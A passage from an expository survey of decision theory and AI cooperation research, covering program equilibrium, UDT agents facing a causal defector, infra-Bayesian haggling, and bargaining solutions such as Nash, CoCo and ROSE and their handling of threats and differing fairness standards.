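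Read in this way, FairBot plays *grim trigger*, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If both players use it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and value each round at *d* times the round before, continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), because the player gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if *d* is one half or more.

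Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) argues more generally that even a one-shot game becomes a repeated one, because agents learn to predict each other by playing it many times, either in reality or in their imaginations. The imaginary rounds follow one another in "logical time", which is the order of reasoning rather than clock time. *Logical Time*, a post introducing the idea, presents it as an informal aid to intuition and advises readers not to take it too seriously.

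Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many other outcomes possible. According to the *folk theorem* of game theory, if the players are patient enough, equilibria of the repeated game can produce nearly every combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing the game's outcomes. The condition is that each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one equilibrium, both players always cooperate and get 3 each. In another, both cooperate in half the rounds and only the first player defects in the other half, so the first averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second player accepts this because the first would otherwise defect in every round. Both players always defecting, for 1 each, is also an equilibrium.

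Lin and colleagues explain that programs that read each other can sustain a similarly wide range of outcomes in a single game, though that range usually requires repeated play. Glass adds that, according to 2025 work by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, programs that rely on simulation can't reach the whole range unless they share a source of randomness.

Agents therefore face a problem of *equilibrium selection*, which is how to all end up in the same equilibrium and have it be a good one. Demski compares this to replacing the Prisoner's Dilemma with a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate is better off catching a rabbit alone. He suspects that any good model of how UDT agents come to trust each other must depart significantly from UDT, because selecting an equilibrium seems to require learning, even if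 the agents learn only about logic.

### Strategies written in prose

Glass tested a version of program equilibrium in which the programs are short documents in plain English. In each round, one player, the "dictator", has 60 units and must either share them equally with the other player, the "recipient", or keep them all. The dictator's strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's. A large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

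The utility of receiving *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so each additional unit is worth less than the last. Taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient, while sharing is worth 3.43 to each. Sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. An agent therefore gains overall if it shares with up to five others for each additional agent it persuades to share with it.

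| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperative strategies, except overly generous ones | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.43 |

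The top three are also the only strategies that no other strategy *weakly dominates*, meaning that no other does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Two other language models judged the same 81 pairs; one agreed with the first model on 79 of them and the other on 78.

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, it faces a selection problem, because "share if the other would share" is satisfied whether both share or both take. Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate, but nothing in Mirror's text determines which outcome two Mirrors reach. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the judge rather than to the strategy. A less sympathetic judge could have read the same documents and had both players take.

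The other place is the conflict between Cooperation coalition and Chivalry. Both share with cooperators and take from selfish players, but the coalition also takes from players who always share, because they support defectors. Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from players who always share, so the two strategies take from each other. Glass modelled how a population would change if successful strategies became more common. From 2,000 random starting mixtures, the coalition survived in about 80 per cent and the always-sharing strategy almost disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry survived, the coalition almost disappeared, and the always-sharing strategy was safe. In both final populations, nearly everyone shares with nearly everyone else, but members of the two populations could still punish each other if they met.

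These results depend on the nine strategies chosen and on the payoffs. If utility were the number of units received, sharing would create no joint gain, and there would be no case for cooperating. In the model, players also always follow the strategies they publish. Real agents would have to check whether the other player would do so.

### A causal agent among UDT agents

Agents that can't read each other's code may still cooperate because they know they reason alike, as UDT twins do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who reasons differently can defect without being identified, as in Dai's problem of hidden defectors, one of the seven problems he listed in 2023.

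There are two UDT agents and one causal agent. Someone picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player can tell which kind of agent the other is. A UDT agent that gets to play has an even chance of facing the other UDT agent, which chooses as it does, and an even chance of facing the causal agent, which always defects. Its expected payoffs are

cooperating: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

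defecting: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

The UDT agents therefore cooperate. The causal agent always meets a cooperator, defects, and gets 5.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a larger version that he credits to Dai, with one causal agent and 99 "logical" agents, a family that includes UDT and FDT agents. If everyone plays everyone else once, each logical agent gets 3 from each of the other 98, or 294 in total, while the causal agent gets 5 from each of the 99, or 495. If the logical agents all defected, each would get only 99.

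Dai questions the argument that any agent would want to become more like a UDT agent if it could. In the three-player game, the causal agent would get 3 instead of 5 if it turned into a third UDT agent, so it has good reason to stay as it is. Dai does not conclude that the UDT agents are choosing badly, since they would do worse if they all defected.

In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one person argued that the causal agent benefits from being in the minority, not from its decision theory. If two groups each choose a strategy to maximise their own members' average score, the members of the smaller group do better. Dai answered that the situation is not symmetrical, because a single UDT agent with two causal agents has no advantage. All three defect and get 1.

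The commenter then suggested making it symmetrical by imagining two groups that can each coordinate internally but care only about themselves. The larger group still does best by cooperating, and the smaller group by defecting. Dai objected that UDT agents don't cooperate because they care about one another. If one of them could take over another without bad consequences for itself, it would. The commenter wondered whether such restraint might nevertheless follow from the right decision theory. An agent that had just woken up and not yet looked at the world, or even at its own utility function, could commit to cooperating with every other agent in that position. It would expect to gain, because it might turn out to be any of them. This is another veil of ignorance, and it works only if the agents set it up in the same way.

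Another commenter thought the causal agent profits by passing as something it is not. Dai replied that nobody is deceived, because everyone knows there is a causal agent and how likely they are to meet it. The commenter said the causal agent's real advantage was that it could choose differently from the others, so a UDT agent with slightly different code might defect too. Dai hoped that small differences in code would not matter. Otherwise, he said, the claim that UDT agents cooperate would have little practical importance, because there is no reason to expect them all to have identical code. The commenter was not sure this hope was justified.

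How much similarity the agents need can be calculated. Suppose that two UDT agents with different code make the same choice with probability *m*. Using the same payoffs and the same even chance of meeting the causal agent, a UDT agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects

cooperating: 0.5 × 3*m* = 1.5*m*

defecting: 0.5 × (5 − 4*m*) + 0.5 × 1 = 3 − 2*m*.

Cooperating is better if *m* is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Without the causal agent, the threshold was 5/7, or about 71 per cent, so one hidden defector makes cooperation between imperfectly similar agents more fragile.

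A third commenter pointed out that the result depends on what happens after the game. If the causal agent could use its lead to gain further advantages and eventually take over, the UDT agents might do better to defect from the start. They might also defect to discourage people from creating causal agents, but this would work only if whatever creates causal agents responds to incentives, which a random mutation does not. The commenter concluded that no decision theory is best in every population.

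### Learning that other agents are similar

All these calculations assume that the agents already know how closely their choices match. For UDT, working this out leads back to the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn about similarity using ordinary conditional probabilities. The work is mathematical and builds on AIXI.

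A standard learning agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own choices as something separate. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have hypotheses about whole universes, including themselves. Each hypothesis predicts both what the agent will do next and what it will perceive. The agent revises its beliefs after every action and perception. To evaluate an action, it calculates the reward it expects conditional on taking that action.

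Each hypothesis covers both the agent and its surroundings, so the agent's own choice can be evidence about another player's. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 45 per cent to a universe in which both players cooperate, 45 per cent to one in which both defect, and 5 per cent to each of the two in which their choices differ. Given that the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 90 per cent. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

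An agent's expectation of similarity can come from its prior, without an extra assumption. Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe containing two copies of a program has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated programs, because the program has to be written out only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

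The agent can learn successfully only if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of truth*. This condition is difficult to meet if the universe contains other agents that are just as complicated and are trying to predict the first one. Adding each agent's behaviour to the other's hypotheses changes what both agents do, so the hypotheses are out of date again. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised predictors whose hypotheses already include agents that use the same predictor.

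Agents with a grain of truth provably come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to other agents' choices. Agents can cooperate in such an equilibrium, as twins can in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't have to. If two agents are each convinced that the other will defect no matter what, both defect and neither sees any evidence that would change its mind. A stronger kind of equilibrium, which takes into account the true similarities between agents, requires additional conditions.

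These agents avoid logical counterfactuals by following a version of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting. Their agents must give every action some probability so that they can condition on it, but conditioning on a very unlikely action can still mislead them, as it misled the agent that always turned left. The agents cooperate with their twins, but would refuse to pay Omega after tails because they are updateful.

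### Infra-Bayesian haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which expands a draft by Kosoy, describes her approach to cooperation, in which agents play the same game repeatedly and gradually lower their demands. The agents don't need to be similar or to read each other's code. The approach is part of *infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy's theory of how to learn when none of an agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. A hypothesis can describe what the other players might do without giving each possibility a probability. The agent values a hypothesis by the payoff it could guarantee itself if that hypothesis were true.

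Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior over them. It then repeats these steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience has contradicted.
2. From the rest, it selects those with the highest value.
3. It picks one of these at random, using its prior.
4. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, and then returns to the first step.

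The agent is therefore as optimistic as its experience allows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it begins by assuming that it can defect every time while the other cooperates, for a payoff of 5. If the other agent begins with the same assumption, both immediately find out that they are wrong. They then try hypotheses that would let them defect most of the time, find that those are wrong too, and move on to less optimistic ones. Every list includes a hypothesis that allows the other players to do anything. No experience can contradict this hypothesis, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the value of this hypothesis is 1, which the agent can guarantee by always defecting.

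Two agents that have come down to 3 still have to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, under which the others will cooperate once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves, and will keep cooperating as long as the agent does. Each agent tries passwords of different lengths. If both happen to finish one at the same moment, each sees the other cooperate as its hypothesis predicted. Neither then has a reason to try something else, so they go on cooperating.

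How quickly each agent concedes determines how they divide the gains. In a simplified calculation, agents A and B each start by demanding 5 and lower their demands at steady rates until some mixture of outcomes gives both what they ask for.

| Pace of conceding | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at the same pace** | 3 | 3 |
| **A twice as fast as B** | about 2.14 | about 3.57 |
| **A more than six times as fast as B** | 1 | 1 |

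In the second case, A always cooperates, while B defects in about 29 per cent of the rounds. In the third, A's demand falls to 1 before B's has fallen far enough for them to agree. A can then follow the hypothesis that allows anything, so it defects forever, and B can do no better than to defect too. An agent therefore gains by conceding slowly, but conceding too slowly prevents agreement. The pace depends on the prior, because an agent with many ambitious hypotheses takes longer to discard them, and perhaps also on the agent's patience.

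The source proves one result about this procedure. If the true behaviour of the other players fits one of the agent's hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least roughly the value of that hypothesis in the long run. The source only conjectures that two agents will usually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. Under this conjecture, their behaviour will settle either near such an outcome or in a pattern where one player secures its guaranteed minimum and the other makes the best reply.

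The argument has several gaps. The agents may accidentally rule out useful passwords before their demands are compatible. The model leaves out hypotheses with exact probabilities. It also assumes that agents can recover from any mistake, which isn't true against an opponent who plays grim trigger. One early defection would limit the agent to a payoff of 1 forever. The agents also have to keep meeting. According to the source, a population in which they face new opponents each round would require a new idea. In her own review, which she describes as "hardly impartial", Kosoy calls the argument informal and says there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture. She hopes to extend the argument to one-shot games in which players can read each other's code.

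### Haggling among three agents

If there are more than two players, some of them can reach an agreement without the rest. A group forms a coalition once its members have a joint strategy that secures all their demands, whatever the outsiders do. The members keep to that strategy from then on, while the outsiders continue to lower their demands.

Coalitions can leave every player worse off on average, even if the players are identical. Suppose each of three players names a partner. If two name each other, they get 3 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets 2.5. The players start by demanding 3, and eventually two of them name each other. Each player has a two-in-three chance of being in the pair, so its expected payoff is 2, less than the 2.5 it would get if nobody paired up. In other games, a coalition can settle on an outcome that isn't Pareto-efficient even when judged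 after the fact. Kosoy at first claimed that haggling agents always reach Pareto-efficient outcomes, but withdrew the claim while answering Dai's questions about the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

She now expects one of three results in that game, depending on how quickly the agents concede. The payoffs below assume the same random pairing as before.

| Pace of conceding | Behaviour | Average payoffs |
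|---|---|---|
| **All three identical** | All cooperate | 3, 3, 3 |
| **Two concede quickly together, one slowly** | Two cooperate, one defects | 1.5, 1.5, 5 |
| **Each at a very different pace** | All may defect | 1, 1, 1 |

In the second case, the two faster agents lower their demands to 1.5 each, which they can secure by cooperating whatever the third agent does. The third agent is still demanding 5 and gets it. In the third case, no two agents are ever ready to accept 1.5 at the same time, so each in turn lowers its demand to 1, which it can get alone.

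Dai asked whether the causal agent would be willing to become a haggler, since it had good reason not to become a UDT agent. Kosoy answered that at least one kind of haggler, which concedes slowly enough to keep defecting while the other two cooperate, would do no worse than the causal agent. The causal agent would therefore lose nothing by switching theories, provided it could choose the right prior. But if all three could choose how slowly to concede, each would want to be the slowest, and if they were all too slow in different ways, they might all end up with 1. Kosoy compared this choice to Chicken, where conceding slowly is like going straight.

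She thinks no theory could avoid this dependence on the prior. A rock in the road is like a Chicken player who always goes straight, and every sensible driver swerves for it. If one ideal theory gave a unique result in every game, two drivers following it would have to treat each other symmetrically, so each would do worse than the rock. In her view, which prior does best depends on the environment.

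Dai found Kosoy's account of the three-agent game plausible if the mathematics works out, but said he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the choice is subjective, as it is for a single agent learning about the world, and asked what was still missing.

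## Dividing the gains and resisting threats

Two agents that both want an agreement can still disagree about its terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious binding agreement is for both players to cooperate, but in Chicken each driver prefers a different efficient outcome.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing an agreement. It uses the set of payoff pairs that the parties can reach together, including by tossing a coin between options, and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. If A would get *d*ᴬ and B would get *d*ᴮ, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises

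(A's payoff − *d*ᴬ) × (B's payoff − *d*ᴮ),

among those that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. Suppose A and B can share $10 but get nothing if they disagree. If A's share is *x*, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), which is highest when each gets $5.

Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four axioms. One is that the agreement is Pareto-efficient. The others are:

- *Symmetry*: if the parties are in identical positions, they get the same.
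- *Invariance*: measuring one party's utility in different units, or adding a constant to it, does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Invariance explains why the rule multiplies gains instead of adding them. Doubling all of B's utilities doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest product. A rule that maximised the sum would start to favour B.

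The last axiom is the most disputed. Suppose A can't use more than $5. This removes only divisions that the parties would not have chosen, so the Nash solution is still $5 each. The rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because it gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is now $5 for A and $10 for B, so A gets $3.33 and B gets $6.67.

### How a threat changes the division

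Both rules take the disagreement point as given, but a party that can bind itself can change it. Suppose A commits to an act that will cost A $1 and B $4 if they fail to agree. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −4), and the product becomes

(*x* + 1) × (10 − *x* + 4) = (*x* + 1) × (14 − *x*).

This is highest at *x* = 6.5, so A gets $6.50 and B gets $3.50. Each is $7.50 better off than if the talks had failed. They reach an agreement, so A never carries out the threat, but making it has earned A $1.50.

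More generally, a threat that would cost A *a* dollars and B *b* dollars moves (*b* − *a*)/2 dollars from B to A, as long as both parties still gain from agreeing. The threat therefore benefits A if it would hurt B more than A. B can respond with a matching threat. If both threats would take effect together, each party would lose $5 without an agreement. The solution then returns to $5 each, but failing to agree would now cost the parties $10 in total.

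A's threat works only if B expects A to carry it out. An updateful A would not spend a dollar to hurt B after the talks had failed, but an updateless A might. If B's policy is to concede nothing to threats and A knows this, A gains nothing by threatening, so the result again depends on who commits first.

### The CoCo value

The *CoCo value* includes the struggle over the disagreement point in its calculation. Its name is short for "cooperative-competitive", and it applies to games in which the players can pay each other. It splits every pair of payoffs into a part that the players share and a part over which they compete:

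A's payoff = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

B's payoff = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

In the cooperative part, both players want the highest total, *M*. The competitive part is a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains, the other loses. Its value, *w*, is the most A can guarantee itself and the most B can be forced to give up. The CoCo value is *M*/2 + *w* for A and *M*/2 − *w* for B.

If the payoffs in Chicken are in dollars, the highest total is $6, when both drivers swerve. In the competitive part, a driver who goes straight gets half the difference between the payoffs, which is $1.50 if the other swerves and zero if they crash. A driver who swerves gets either zero or −$1.50, so both go straight, *w* is zero, and each driver's CoCo value is $3. The crash doesn't affect the division because it would hurt both drivers equally.

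In the $10 example, A's threat does affect the division. If A does nothing, the difference between the payoffs is zero. If A carries out the threat, the difference is −1 − (−4), or $3, so *w* is $1.50. A's CoCo value is $6.50 and B's is $3.50, as in the Nash solution with the threat.

### More players, and games without money

The *Shapley value* is a rule for dividing gains among any number of players. Suppose the players join a group one at a time. Each player's share is the amount their arrival adds to the group's total, averaged over all possible orders of joining. For example, suppose a factory has one owner and ten workers, and earns $1 for each worker provided the owner takes part. A worker adds $1 when joining after the owner and nothing when joining before, so each worker's share is 50 cents. The owner gets the remaining $5.

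If two people instead each own half of the factory, and both halves are essential, a worker adds $1 only when joining after both owners. This happens in one third of the orders, so each worker's share drops to about 33 cents, and the owners get $6.67 between them. The division therefore depends on who counts as a separate player, even when the factory itself is unchanged.

Calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for what each group of players could earn. For this figure, the forum user Diffractor, who wrote a sequence of posts on bargaining in 2022, uses the CoCo value of the group when it plays as one player against everyone else. Diffractor also extends the CoCo value to games in which the players cannot pay each other. At any efficient outcome, a small gain for one player means a loss for the other, and the ratio between gain and loss can serve as the exchange rate of an imaginary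 currency.

For example, let *u* be Alice's utility and *v* be Bob's, and suppose they can reach any outcome up to the curve

*v* = 12 − *u*².

Alice and Bob both get zero if they disagree. At the outcome where Alice's utility *u* is 2 and Bob's utility *v* is 8, a small gain for Alice means a loss four times as large for Bob, so one unit of her utility is worth four of his. Her gain of 2 is then worth 8, the same as Bob's gain, and neither has to compensate the other. At the outcome where both get 3, one unit of Alice's utility is worth six of Bob's. Her gain is worth 18 and his is worth 3, so she would have to compensate him to equalise their gains, but they have no currency to do it in. Only (2, 8) requires no compensation. It also maximises the product *uv*, which makes it the Nash solution.

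According to its summary, Diffractor's sequence *Unifying Bargaining* proves that the CoCo value, the Shapley value and the Nash solution are "all equivalent". More exactly, they are special cases of one general solution, each for a different kind of game. Diffractor found this solution independently but credits it to the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1963.

Solutions other than Harsanyi's also include these special cases. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) starts from a model of how a group might bargain. The model gives the Shapley value if the players can pay each other, and the Nash solution if the only alternative to full agreement is no agreement at all. In other games it gives the Maschler–Owen consistent value, which is different from Harsanyi's solution. A solution that is right in the special cases may therefore be wrong in general.

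### Why the CoCo value rewards threats

Suppose a player becomes able, at no cost to itself, to do something its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor points out that this can raise the player's CoCo value by $500. The largest possible difference between the two payoffs grows by $1,000, and the player gets half of that. If everyone used the CoCo value to divide gains, they would all have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, even though they would never have to carry them out.

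Kosoy was not convinced that this is a fault. She thinks people find the result ugly partly because they care about one another, a concern that already belongs in their utility functions, and partly because they live under existing agreements, which seem to no longer hold when they think about threats. She does not think either reaction shows that the solution is wrong as an ideal.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that gaining actions never makes a player worse off. The game of Chicken is a counterexample. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If someone fits a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time, and the driver does worse.

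The proof that a player must get at least its CoCo value depends on the axiom. The proof starts with a game in which A has only its most threatening action and B has an extra button that gives both players their CoCo values, which B would press. It then restores A's other actions, which by the axiom cannot reduce what A gets. Finally, it removes the button, which makes no difference because B can reach the same result in other ways. Diffractor objects to the step that restores A's other actions. A person might pay a great deal to an opponent who, through no one's choice, could do nothing but harm, but need not pay an opponent who could have done something else.

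Diffractor first suggested a different disagreement point, or fallback: a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither can gain by choosing another. In the $10 example, A would lose a dollar by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. The fallback is therefore to do nothing, and A and B get $5 each.

The main difficulty is that a game can have many such fallbacks, as Chicken shows. If the fallback is that the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, they start from $4 and $1. Both swerving would add $1 to their total, so splitting the gain equally leaves them with $4.50 and $1.50. If the fallback is a coin toss to decide who goes straight, they start from $2.50 each and end with $3 each. The drivers would have to bargain over the fallback before bargaining over the gains.

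A commenter objected that dismissing a threat because nobody would want to carry it out is updateful reasoning. An updateless driver might do best with a policy of going straight if the talks fail, and would then actually go straight. The commenter suggested that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This is hard to find out if the parties always agree, so it might have to be learned from occasional failures.

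### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal was the *ROSE value*, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In its simplest version, Alice can do nothing except pay Bob. Suppose Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him and nothing to Alice, while another is worth $30 to him and $40 to her. The second action has the higher total value, $70, so Alice pays Bob just over $11 to choose it. He ends up with about $41 and she ends up with about $29. Alice would not pay more if Bob could also hurt her badly, because she pays him only for giving up what he would have done for his own benefit.

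For this one-sided case, Diffractor proves that this is the only division that satisfies a set of five axioms. They include Pareto efficiency, a guarantee that each player gets at least what it could secure alone, and a requirement that certain threats make no difference.

When both players can act, the ROSE value averages two imaginary games. In each, one player has the "initiative". It commits to a strategy and pays the other the least that will persuade them to choose the reply with the highest total. If A commits to strategy *s*, the surplus A can keep is

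S(*s*) = (highest total, given *s*) − (B's highest payoff, given *s*).

Let *E*ᴬ be the largest surplus A can obtain in this way, *E*ᴮ the largest B can obtain, and *M* the highest total in the whole game. With the initiative, A gets *E*ᴬ and B gets the rest of *M*. The two are then reversed. On average, A gets

½ × (*M* + *E*ᴬ − *E*ᴮ),

and B gets ½ × (*M* + *E*ᴮ − *E*ᴬ).

In Chicken, a driver with the initiative commits to going straight. The highest total is then $5 and the other driver's best payoff is $1, which leaves a surplus of $4. If both drivers swerve, the total is $6, so the other driver can do better by offering to pay for that outcome. The driver with the initiative still gets $4, and the other gets $2. Each driver has the initiative half the time, so each has a ROSE value of $3.

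Suppose every player has buttons that destroy anyone's utility, up to a fixed limit, and can press them alongside any other action without losing utility themselves. Diffractor proves that being able to threaten others with these buttons doesn't change any player's ROSE value, whatever the limit. If A presses a button that destroys $1,000 of B's payoff, the highest total and B's highest payoff both fall by $1,000. The surplus is the difference between the two, so it stays the same.

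Diffractor first extended the ROSE value to more players by treating groups as single players and then applying the Shapley value, but this failed in an example with a bomb in a shared house. The bomb counts as a player that loses $1 if it doesn't explode, and the others lose far more if it does. The method gave the bomb a value only slightly above −$1, although it could get zero by exploding. The final version puts the individual players in a random order of initiative and guarantees each at least what it could secure alone.

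### Where the ROSE value falls short

The theorem about buttons covers only threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does, but most real threats are conditional. Suppose Bob can take $8 and leave Alice $2, or take $2 and leave her $8. If Alice can only pay, the ROSE value gives Bob $8 and Alice $2. Now suppose she can commit to destroying Bob's money if he takes $8 but not if he takes $2. With this commitment, the highest total is still $10, but the most Bob can get is $2. Alice's surplus rises from $2 to $8, and her ROSE value from $2 to $5.

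The threat has moved $3 from Bob to Alice. It would have moved the same amount with $8,000 of Bob's money at risk, because Alice's gain depends on what she would get if Bob gave in. Diffractor regards this as a large improvement on the CoCo value, though not a complete defence. One attempted fix had the same weakness. Diffractor later reported another that provably avoids it, but said a lot of work remained.

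The ROSE value may also not be unique. If the players cannot pay each other, they again need an outcome that leaves no debts in an imaginary currency, and several may qualify. One of Diffractor's examples has three, so Alice and Bob could each insist on a different one. Diffractor suggests that they bargain over which to choose, using the same method, and repeat this if they still disagree. Every ROSE solution to a bargaining problem is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way, so each round should narrow their disagreement. But Diffractor has not proved that the process works, or that every game has a ROSE solution of this kind.

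A reader raised a more ordinary problem. Bob has baked some bread that he can only give to Alice or throw away, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent. But the ingredients cost him a dollar, and he would stop baking if he expected to be paid so little. Alice would therefore have to agree to a price of at least $1.01 before he started. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she could pay $1.01 either way, or $2.02 only if she wants it. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, she would then be paying for something she already has.

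The price also depends on how one describes the game. The reader treats the payment as something Alice adds to persuade Bob. Suppose instead that the price is one of the terms both must accept, and that the bread is worth $5 to Alice. Whichever player has the initiative can then insist on the whole $5, so the ROSE value divides it equally and Bob gets $2.50.

### Learners with different standards of fairness

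Even without threats, two parties may each make an offer they sincerely consider fair and still fail to agree. Suppose two players each choose B or S, and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. Someone who wants the highest total prefers B, while someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible prefers S. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' average payoffs. The players toss a coin to decide between B and S, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 instead of 4. All three standards are impartial, since none would change if the players swapped places.

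Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how learning programs handle such disagreements. They trained programs on two games that each have one obvious way to cooperate: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. They also used two bargaining games: a repeated game of matching choices like the one above, and a version of the coin game in which full cooperation benefits one player more. They then paired programs that had not trained together, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiator.

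In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs that used the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than programs that had trained together, and pairs that used different standards did much worse. In the coin game, some programs punished their partner for following a different standard, as if the partner had defected.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each program a set of acceptable standards. If a program noticed its partner following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set. In the matching game, pairs now failed to coordinate only if their sets had no standard in common. But a flexible program that met a partner with a single standard always ended up following that standard. Flexibility therefore avoids failures but makes a program exploitable, which is the trade-off Soto described in Chicken.

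The experiments used small games in which the programs had access to each other's payoffs, and people had written the list of standards. Real negotiators often have to guess what the other side wants. Still, the experiments show that programs can fail to cooperate even when neither tries to take more than its standard allows.

### Refusing some unfair offers

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to be flexible without rewarding people who demand too much. Suppose one person proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder considers $5 each fair but receives an offer of $4, which would leave the proposer with $6. Like the policy of sometimes going straight against a bound driver in Chicken, Yudkowsky's rule keeps the other party's expected payoff just below its fair share. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly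 less than

5/6 × $6 = $5,

and would have done better to offer $5.

For any lower offer, the responder divides $5 by the amount the proposer would keep, and accepts with a probability just under the result.

| Offer | Accept with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$4** | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| **$3** | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| **$2** | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
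| **$1** | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The drawback is that some agreements fail. At an offer of $4, the responder refuses slightly more than one time in six, and both then get nothing. On average, they together lose about $1.67 of the $10. The responder must carry out these refusals even if the proposer sincerely believed the offer was fair.

Yudkowsky also states the rule without probabilities, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Each party starts with the outcome it considers fair, such as (100, 100), where the first number is its own payoff. It may then accept a series of outcomes that give it less, such as (98, 99) and (96, 98), as long as the other party also gets less than it would from the fair outcome. Unless their ideas of fairness are very different, the two series should meet at an outcome better than no agreement.

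The other party's alternatives can undermine this penalty. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer accepts half as many paperclips as it wants, at an unfairly low price. If it can get the same deal next door, it ends up with all the paperclips it wanted at that price. The penalty has to take such opportunities into account.

A responder must also take into account people who give in too easily. If one responder in ten always accepts $4, a proposer who offers $4 gets $6 from that person every time. To stop the proposer from gaining on average, the others can accept only about 81 per cent of the time, instead of 83. If half of all responders always accept, the figure for the rest falls to 67 per cent.

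Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version, in which each party gets what the other considers fair for it. If the proposer thinks a fair division is $6 for itself and $4 for the responder, and the responder thinks it is $5 each, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $4, so only $1 is wasted. A party can't gain by exaggerating its own fair share, since its standard determines only what the other gets. But it doesn't lose anything by exaggerating either, so it could do so to harm the other party, or threaten to. In Yudkowsky's version, each further demand leaves the party making it at least slightly worse off. *Cooperative Oracles* sets out a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea for any number of players, each with a "fair set" of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited.

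In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni doubts that both parties would always agree to Yudkowsky's series of offers. He imagines an AI system, Clippy, that expects another, Friendly, to back down. Clippy worries that Friendly will demand more if both adopt the procedure, because disagreement will then be less harmful, so it prefers not to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary promise.

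### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* as a way to make disagreement less harmful without first deciding whose demand is fair. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the players play a game so that each is sure to do at least as well as they would have without it, whatever the outcome would have been. The players don't need to know how likely each outcome was.

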